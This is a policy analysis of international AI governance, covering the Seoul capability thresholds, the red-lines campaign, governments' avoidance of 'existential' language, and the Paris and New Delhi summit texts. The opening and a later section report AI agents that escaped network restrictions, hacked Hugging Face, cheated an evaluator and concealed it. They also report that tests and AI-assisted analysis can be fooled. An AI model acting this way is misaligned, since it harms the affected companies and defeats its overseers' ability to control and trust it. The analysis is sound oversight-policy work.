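In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, examined the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel found that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

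| Ability in the Ministerial Statement | Evidence from the incident | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | None | No |
| Evading oversight by circumventing safeguards | Agents got around network restrictions | Yes |
| Evading oversight by manipulation and deception | Agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | Yes |
| Evading oversight by replicating and adapting without approval | Agents exchanged messages, which is not the same as copying themselves | Not on this evidence |

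The incident therefore meets the oversight criterion, since any one of the three examples is enough. A sceptic could fairly reply that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, so their break-in shows what they could do rather than what they tend to do. That objection is much weaker for the attempt to hide the cheating, which was not part of the exercise. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that the case was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals".

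Whether the risk was severe is harder to settle. The known damage was limited: Scientific American reported that, by Hugging Face's account, the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. But the ministers were concerned with what a capability could lead to, so limited damage here doesn't rule out a severe risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models could exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems "absent sufficient safeguards", which is close to the ministers' condition, "without appropriate mitigations". However, bypassing a profanity filter also circumvents a safeguard, and nobody would call that a severe risk. The ministers didn't say where between these two cases a risk becomes severe, so governments could disagree about this incident and each cite the statement.

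The incident also shows two gaps in the Seoul text. First, the same break-in would have met neither criterion if a criminal gang had directed it, because the agents would have been obeying people and the ministers did not list hacking. Second, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, but these agents did their damage in the laboratory, during training and testing. The planned thresholds would have been wider, since they were also to cover risks from designing and developing models.

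Even a clear finding of severe risk would not have obliged anyone to act. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US Congress, complained that companies still report such incidents voluntarily. A threshold with a duty to report as its fourth step would have given other governments a right to be told about the incident.

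### The case for agreeing thresholds between states

A failure in one country can cause damage in another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If governments agreed on what counts as crossing a threshold, their reports would at least be comparable.

Thresholds also let governments agree on a response without agreeing on how likely the danger is. A government that doubts AI will ever be much use to terrorists gives up little by accepting rules that apply only if it becomes so. In its preliminary report of July 2026, summarised in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the UN panel warned of an "evidence dilemma", where it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it. Thresholds help with this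 because governments decide beforehand which evidence will be enough.

Competition between countries is another reason to act together. If only one government made developers hold back a dangerous model, they could move to a country with looser rules. An agreement removes the incentive to move only among the countries that join it. According to the panel's report, 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China, so an agreement without both countries would miss most of the computing power used for advanced AI. China did not sign in Seoul. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). For now, the two countries' positions are a greater obstacle than any technical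 problem with thresholds.

### Unreliable tests, disputed levels and commercial secrecy

A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it, and a model that passes may have hidden an ability. The agents at OpenAI cheated the system that was evaluating them. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later used AI to help analyse what had happened. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". Testing itself can also be dangerous, as Hugging Face found.

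Defenders of thresholds can answer that governments should set them well below the capability level they fear and not rely on a single test. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed to aviation and medicine, which combine incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but warned that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. A safety margin helps when a test somewhat underestimates a model's abilities, but it does little if the model hides an ability completely, so the objection still largely stands.

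Governments may also disagree about where to set a threshold. A country with leading AI companies has more to lose from a low threshold, while other countries bear some of the risk and earn little of the profit. Agreement is easier when crossing the threshold has mild consequences, because a government that would reject an automatic ban at a low threshold might accept a duty to notify others or attend a meeting.

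The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they would have to rely on other countries to judge whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. This would help, but countries that accepted would depend on Britain's judgement as well as the developer's.

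Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Straits Times article on the panel's July report. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the July incident, but The Indian Express reported that it dictated the terms. The company confined METR's investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been misbehaving for about two months, and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

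The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial answer. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under strict confidentiality rules, so companies can show that they are not making weapons without revealing trade secrets. A similar arrangement could work for AI if companies had to admit the inspectors. The arrangement would also have to keep the tests confidential, since publishing questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one.

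### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners tried to revive the idea of shared limits sixteen months after Seoul. On 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. The two non-profits that run the campaign, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, timed the launch for the UN General Assembly, where governments were holding their own meetings on AI (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025).

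Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories. The campaign later claimed on its website that over 300 prominent figures had signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed in his own name, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In effect, a red line on a model's behaviour is a capability threshold that triggers a ban when crossed. The organisers' examples include systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction and systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Another example is the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical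 infrastructure by hacking, which the Seoul ministers did not cover.

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. A ban on systems that can "significantly" improve themselves needs a test and a threshold for "significantly", just as the ministers' wording needs them for "meaningfully assist". The organisers acknowledge that leading AI companies have already set their own critical levels and that someone would have to harmonise them.

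To show that agreement is possible, they cite arms treaties that rival powers concluded during the Cold War. This comparison is more encouraging about reaching agreements than about enforcing them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But AI models would be harder to monitor than bulky chemical stockpiles, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in secret.

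No government signed, but this is not evidence of refusal because the organisers invited only individuals and organisations. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also report six workshops, with participants from Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, the EU and elsewhere, though sending an official to a workshop does not commit a government to anything.

The organisers also claim that Chinese Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the campaign began, so he can't have been responding to it, and the claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with his government's rejection of global rules.

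The organisers had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and begin moving towards a treaty by the end of the year. By the end of November, governments had not agreed on any. Burnham was by then calling for nations to "draw a line in the sand", meaning the principle that humans must always retain control of AI. He hoped the G20 would sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

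## Existential risk in speeches and in joint texts

The Seoul ministers, and the campaigners who later called for red lines, were concerned with what a model can do. On the separate question of how much humanity could lose, governments have been far more guarded in their joint texts than some of their leaders have been in speeches.

### The vocabulary of the joint texts

The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris Statement of February 2025, or Finland and Norway's Call for Control of September 2026. The Call for Control also omits "catastrophic". The gravest description of harm in the five texts is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the Bletchley Declaration, which is the oldest of them.

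Governments have called other dangers "existential". In their June 2021 communiqué, G7 leaders wrote that climate change and the loss of biodiversity "pose an existential threat to people, prosperity, security, and nature". In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a statement of aims for international cooperation, without a vote. Near the beginning, the member states say that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They don't list the risks there, so accepting the sentence doesn't commit a government to the view that AI is one of them. A diplomat could still argue that AI must be included, since the Pact discusses new technologies at length.

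### What leaders said before Bletchley

Three leaders whose governments or institutions endorsed the Bletchley Declaration spoke about the end of humanity in the weeks before it or on the day it was issued. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, did so first, in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She warned against underestimating "the very real threats" and read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". She then proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the one for climate change, to advise governments on AI.

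In late October, the British government published its own assessment, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, alongside its discussion paper on frontier AI. The study, by the Government Office for Science, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned or poorly controlled. It also noted that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. According to the study, a model would first need some control over critical systems, such as weapons or finance, and would then have to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The harm could also be indirect, for example if the model's actions set off a war.

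Rishi Sunak presented these findings in a speech in London on 26 October, six days before the summit. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the same statement on extinction that von der Leyen quoted. He then told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said, "I don't want to be alarmist". He acknowledged that some experts thought such an outcome would never happen, but he argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did.

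US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. She described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said that people call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She then asked, if a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, "is that not existential for him?" Researchers define existential risk more narrowly, excluding both the old man's case and a weapon that kills millions of people but leaves the rest of humanity able to recover. Harris wanted governments to deal with both mass harms and harms to individuals, and using the word more broadly helped her to present them together.

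Von der Leyen and Sunak both borrowed the word "extinction" from experts. Quoting someone else lets a politician put a grave possibility on record without saying how likely they think it is. Harris also began with other people's description of these threats, but she added in her own voice that they "without question, are profound". The speeches are good evidence that all three leaders considered extinction possible enough to mention in public. None of them said it was likely, and Sunak said it was unlikely.

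### The Security Council from 2023 to 2025

UN Security Council meetings allow a better comparison between countries because speakers address the same subject on the same day. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea held the third in September 2025 and France the fourth a year later.

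In July 2023 the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. He said that the scale of the coming changes was "impossible for us to comprehend fully" but that the gains to humanity "will surely be immense" (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The Chinese image suggests loss of control, while the American warning concerns misuse by governments.

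Mozambique's ambassador said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an "existential" risk. Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who later chaired a session at Bletchley, spoke as an invited expert and told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the December 2024 meeting. The United States invited the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Britain published the statement by its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, under the optimistic title *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, delivered the gravest-sounding line, that the fate of humanity must never be left to "the 'black box' of an algorithm" (*Secretary-General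 Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*). He said this after a passage on weapons and targeting, so he was demanding that humans keep control of the use of force, not forecasting extinction. He repeated the thought the following September, again in an argument about weapons (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*).

The United Nations' transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records speeches by representatives of 26 countries on the afternoon of 24 September 2025. Two of them called AI an existential danger in some form. Software produced the transcript, partly from interpreters' English, so individual words may be wrong.

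Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that "one must agree" with Guterres that AI was "both an existential threat and one of the greatest opportunities of our generation". She had just spoken about drones and robots that have no conscience. Her fear was not of a machine that outwits humanity, since she had also just told the Council that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent. She said it only possessed knowledge that people had gathered and "hallucinates all the time".

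The other was Russia's representative, who said that a race between rival powers to develop AI without regard for everyone's safety could, "like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity's future". The remark suited a speech in which he accused Western countries of widening their technological lead and called the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings exclusive. That is a reason to doubt how much weight Moscow put on the term "existential risk".

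South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, came close to raising existential risk but did not use the term. He said that if AI led to humanity's downfall, "as many experts warn", the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common rules. If AI escaped human control, he expected rampant disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which would be severe harms but fall short of human extinction.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, by contrast listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. No other government speaker that day rejected the idea outright, but most talked about other problems, chiefly disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and unequal access to the technology. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, said in his statement *We must ensure AI strengthens peace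 and security* that "superintelligence is on the horizon", but the dangers he then named were new chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Two years earlier, his predecessors in government had been quoting the statement on extinction.

*‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the UN's press summary, begins by reporting that "speakers" told the Council that misuse or weaponisation of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. Only one or two of them said this, so a journalist who relied on the sentence would wrongly attribute the view to every speaker.

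### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting after AI agents broke into several organisations' systems over the summer. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Most of the headlines came from the guests, who were the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

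*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Bengio, who like Amodei and Altman did not represent a government, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Indian Express. A year earlier he had told the Council that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. An irreversible loss of control would meet the usual definition of an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would have permanently lost the power to decide its future.

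The ministers and ambassadors were more restrained. The table compares how the Council's five permanent members described the danger at the last two meetings. The 2025 entries follow the UN transcript, and the 2026 entries follow Borenstein and Peltz, The Indian Express, and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua.

| Country | 24 September 2025 | 23 September 2026 |
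|---|---|---|
| United States | Preoccupation with "so-called existential risk" endangers progress | Nothing justifies a pause in development |
| China | AI must stay under human control; an arms race or misuse "may lead to disasters" | Development and security matter equally; countries need better emergency response |
| Russia | A race to develop AI could be an existential risk | Reducing risk starts with human control of AI |
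| United Kingdom | New chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation, escalation | Companies cannot be left to prevent disaster |
| France | Disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | AI must not develop faster than people can understand and control its risks |

Britain went furthest. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the executives were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on them to avert a disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right", he added. On a plain reading, he agreed that companies could not be trusted to prevent a disaster by themselves, which is a narrower claim than Amodei's warning about humanity as a whole. He did not say that the disaster could be extinction, although his wording suggests he did not think the executives were exaggerating.

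France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wanted states to regulate AI "to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst", but did not specify what "the worst" would be. His speech was a marked change of tone from a year earlier, when France's representative had focused on disinformation and weapons that might not comply with the laws of war.

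News reports differ slightly on what Kratsios said for the United States. Borenstein and Peltz write that he considered worries about control "not a reason to pause" development. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish radio station's report, and the Chinese report both say that he was talking about the speed of progress. He acknowledged the worry and set it aside in the first version, but may not have mentioned it in the second. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution" but would have the Department of Justice watch it closely, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Since the plan to watch it closely implies some concern, even the American position in 2026 was not a denial of all danger.

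China has been the most consistent of the five. Its representatives spoke of a runaway horse in 2023 and of human control in 2025. The day after the 2026 meeting, President Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). None of the speakers said in these remarks what would happen if control failed.

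Reporters choose the most quotable lines, so an official record might show that some ambassador's use of the word "existential" that day went unreported. But if a permanent member had used it, at least one news agency would probably have reported it.

### The argument from omission

Sceptics sometimes argue that governments can't really believe in existential risk from AI, since they never mention it when they write together. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

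1. A government that believed AI might end humanity would want its joint statements to say so.
2. If many governments wanted a joint statement to say so, it would.
3. The joint statements do not say so.
4. Therefore few governments, if any, believe it.

The third step of the argument holds for the five texts discussed above. The 2021 G7 communiqué also gives the argument real support. When the G7 governments agreed that climate change was an existential threat, they said so in the text. If they had agreed as much about AI at Bletchley two years later, they would probably have at least tried to do the same.

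But the first step is doubtful, because leaders can hold the belief with very different strengths. Sunak thought extinction was possible but very unlikely. A prime minister with that view might well prefer to mention it in a speech, where he has room to add reassurance, and leave it out of a declaration. The British case is especially hard to reconcile with the argument, because Sunak's government was the host and so probably wrote the first draft. If British officials never proposed the word, then a government can take the possibility seriously and still not want it in a joint text. If they did propose it and other governments had it removed, the second step fails.

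That second step does not account for how consensus works. A joint declaration contains only what every signer will tolerate, so a single determined objector can keep a word out. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of the 29 endorsers at Bletchley had a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign anything that mentioned extinction, and that they decided independently. The chance that all 29 would sign is 0.95^29, or about 23 per cent, so the word would probably have been left out even though each government was very likely to accept it. Governments do influence one another, and a host can press reluctant ones to sign, but the calculation shows why a missing word is weak evidence of the typical signer's view.

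In autumn 2023, von der Leyen, Sunak and Harris all spoke about humanity's survival, while the EU, Britain and the United States endorsed a declaration that did not use the word "existential". Anyone who inferred the three speakers' views from the declaration alone would have been wrong about all of them. A new government can also reverse its predecessor's position, as the United States did between Harris's 2023 speech and Kratsios's 2025 attack on "so-called existential risk". A speech is therefore better evidence than an omission, but only about a particular speaker at a particular time.

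The need for consensus is a weaker explanation for the absence of "existential" from the Call for Control. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so neither could veto its wording. Finland and Norway settled the text with a small group of like-minded governments and could have included "existential". They chose to leave out even "catastrophic", which the United States and China had both accepted in 2023.

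The sponsors may not have believed it, or they may have wanted more signatures. The call was open to every country, and blunter wording might have put off hesitant governments. The number of states supporting it rose from 20 to 32 in two months, though nobody can tell whether a blunter text would have attracted fewer. The sponsors may also have thought the word unnecessary, because the call was already about keeping control of frontier AI, and governments can want to prevent a loss of control without agreeing on how bad it would be.

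Disbelief is the least convincing of these explanations, because the September 2026 call leaves out the word "catastrophic" even though the European Union, which signed it, had affirmed at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The EU is unlikely to have dropped that view after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, while appealing for control of frontier AI. Von der Leyen also signed the call, three years after she read out the statement on extinction. She may have changed her mind, but nothing in the call suggests it.

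The call shows that its sponsors did not think extinction was the claim to use to gather support, which is evidence about their diplomacy more than their beliefs. A government raising the idea in order to reject it would be better evidence of disbelief. The American speech of September 2025 comes nearest, but in it Kratsios called the preoccupation with existential risk harmful without saying that the probability was zero.

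A government's silence on existential risk doesn't mean that it privately agrees with Bengio, either. If a signer has never addressed the subject in public, its position can't be determined from the joint texts.

### Reasons for avoiding the word

Officials most often point to the evidence. The British study of 2023 could not rule out an existential threat, but it did not establish that one exists. Mozambique made its support for a treaty conditional on credible evidence emerging. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for worrying about control. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Council that independent experts had validated reports of agents escaping containment and concealing that they had cheated. But an agent that breaks into a company's servers is still far from being able to end humanity, and a sceptical minister can accept every fact about the incidents without accepting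 that AI poses an existential risk.

Weak evidence can't be the whole explanation. Governments had no direct evidence of an AI catastrophe in 2023 either, but they still wrote that there was "potential" for one, and they could have written the same about extinction. The reason may be that catastrophes are familiar to governments, which already plan for floods, epidemics and power grid failures, while a government that signed a statement about extinction would soon have to explain to its parliament why it was allowing anyone to build the technology at all.

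Officials also fear alarming the public, as Sunak's reassurances showed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council in 2026 that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could increase public fear and should not drive decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The French minister chairing the meeting had mentioned HAL 9000. Delangue held this view although agents had attacked his own company that summer. He thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry" in who holds powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few companies and everyone else, and he proposed wider use of open-source tools. Hugging Face's business is sharing such tools, so he has a stake in this position, as his rivals do in their warnings.

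Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people regard the AI companies' warnings as a marketing stunt. A firm that describes its product as a danger to humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and the editors of Nature worried in 2023 that such talk would weaken the case for regulation. A minister who repeats the warning may appear to be helping the companies promote their products. Bengio answered that the AI agents' behaviour is well documented, regardless of who profits from discussing it. He also sharply criticised the companies, which "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Suspicion of the companies' motives is a good reason to check their claims against independent work, but it doesn't make the claims false. It also doesn't explain the caution of 2023 very well, since two of the three leaders who spoke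 that autumn quoted a statement signed by the heads of the main AI companies.

For many governments, other problems are more pressing. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that internet coverage there stood at 38 per cent. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism". A leader with a few minutes to speak in New York will use them for problems at home. This explains the balance of the speeches well. It explains the joint texts less well, since they run to a thousand words or more and had room for the word "existential".

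Speakers and reporters also use "existential" for very different dangers. Harris applied it to a cancelled health plan, and Pirc Musar seems to have had armed drones in mind. WSOC-TV's report on the 2025 meeting listed "large-scale misinformation" among the existential threats that experts warn of, alongside engineered pandemics and rogue AIs. Negotiators would have to agree on which of these they meant before putting the word into a declaration. The G7 leaders used it about the climate without defining it, but they were only seven governments and the EU, and decades of scientific reports had already described the danger.

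## From danger to adoption: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

At Bletchley and in Seoul, governments wrote about catastrophic harm and severe risks but avoided the word "existential". In Paris and New Delhi, they used none of these terms. The Paris Statement of February 2025 contains the word "risks" once, and the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 does not contain it. Each text attracted far more signatures than the Bletchley Declaration.

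### The words that replaced "safety" and "catastrophic"

In both texts, governments describe the AI they want using a few adjectives that they do not define. The table gives the usual meanings.

| Word | Usual meaning | Dangers it can express | Dangers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Many people and countries share in AI's benefits and in decisions about it | Unequal access, discrimination, neglect of smaller languages | Misuse of a model that everyone can reach |
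| Sustainable | Compatible with environmental limits and long-term development | Heavy demand for electricity and water | Misuse and loss of control |
| Trustworthy | Deserving people's reliance | Unreliable, biased or deceptive systems | Misuse of a system that works well |
| Secure | Protected against attackers | Theft of a model, tampering, hacking | Harm from a well-protected system |
| Robust | Working properly in unusual or hostile conditions | Breakdowns when conditions change | A system that dependably pursues a harmful goal |

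These five adjectives all describe good qualities, so a government can call for secure and trustworthy AI without accepting that AI is dangerous. They also don't distinguish a chatbot that gives the wrong train times from a model that could help start a pandemic, whereas "catastrophic" describes a harm and gives some idea of its size.

"Trustworthy" is the broadest of these terms. A January 2023 framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines trustworthy AI as reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair, among other things. A system that deceives its operators is not trustworthy by that definition, so the word can cover part of what "loss of control" means. It fits misuse poorly, because a model that accurately answers a terrorist's questions about viruses is reliable for that user.

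"Secure" can mean that an AI system is protected against thieves and hackers, or that a country is protected against threats, which may include AI. Britain mainly meant national security when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, three days after the Paris summit. The New Delhi signers wrote of "security in AI systems", which is closer to protecting the systems themselves.

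### The Paris Statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. The signers of its statement (reproduced in full on Digital Watch, a digital policy website) set six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; a good future for workers; environmental sustainability; and coordination in international governance. Nine countries founded a platform for AI in the public interest, and the signers welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

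The priority on market concentration partly addresses the campaigners' complaint about the growing power of a few technology companies. The Bletchley signers had not addressed that complaint.

The signers give frontier risk much less attention. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They then pledge to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as risks, but of these the Paris statement mentions only disinformation.

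A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, and in Paris some governments signed a separate declaration on weapons. This limit does not explain why the statement omits biological attacks, since a terrorist would misuse a civilian model.

EU governments had approved the text before the summit began. According to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025), all the delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February. The draft that the Council circulated the next day has the same paragraph on safety as the final version. However, a sentence on governance that referred in the draft to work on "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" was changed, and in the final version the signers merely take note of discussions in international forums. So Washington's objections at the summit, whatever they were, did not weaken the wording on safety.

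Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* 57 states, and Aktuálně.cz 61 countries. The Law Gazette reported 60 national governments, plus the EU and the African Union. An early list, which Digital Watch published with the statement, has 73 numbered entries. Only the first 58 are countries, and Estonia appears twice, which probably explains the difference between 57 and 58. The other 15 include UN bodies, the European Commission, research institutes, campaign groups and Hugging Face. The higher country counts may include governments that joined later.

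Besides the United States and Britain, four other Bletchley signatories, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are missing from this list. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. A country's absence from the list does not prove that it refused, however, and three of these four signed in New Delhi a year later.

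### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government declined to give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. The best official evidence is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave to the summit on 11 February, *Remarks: JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In his view, conferences on new technology tend to be too averse to risk, and restricting AI now would unfairly benefit companies that already dominate the field. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

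Vance used European law as his example, saying that small firms faced endless compliance costs under the EU's data protection rules and that some had simply blocked European users. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American model. He said bluntly that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator placed at the top of its transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

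This speech only partly explains the refusal. The signers had expressed very little worry about safety and had not agreed on any rules for developers. But they promised to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations, and the EU's work was among the initiatives they acknowledged. The US government may also have disliked particular words. LBC, a British radio station, mentioned reports that American officials had concerns about "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", two of which are in the statement's title.

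A government spokesperson told the BBC why Britain had refused to sign, for its report *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain "agreed with much" of the text, the spokesperson said, but the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated this almost word for word in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), and another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated it in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that any British law on AI would have to fit "within a broader global approach to AI security".

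The two governments gave opposite reasons for refusing to sign. Vance complained of too much regulation, while the British government wanted clearer governance and more on security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could show that Britain was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. The statement's thin paragraph on safety supports the British complaint about national security.

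There are still reasons to doubt the official explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Vallance was asked whether Britain would suggest any amendments, and he named none. In the University of Oxford's comment, the philosopher John Tasioulas thought the refusal came partly from a wish to align with the United States. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied following Washington.

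Britain's later conduct favours the sceptics. In February 2026 it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is vaguer about governance than the Paris Statement and contains nothing on national security. If those two objections had been decisive in Paris, Britain should have refused again. At the first count of signatories, Britain and the United States also made the same choice on every summit text from Bletchley to the Paris Call of November 2026. This is consistent with alignment between them but doesn't prove it, since each government could have had its own reasons.

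### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras": skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. About 300,000 people attended, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), whereas the Bletchley meeting had been closed.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a section on each theme, and in most sections the signers "take note" of a project that countries may choose to join. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the words "safety", "harm" or "frontier".

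In the three-sentence section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signers call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". This makes security a condition for people to adopt AI, but the signers do not say what would happen without it. They add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

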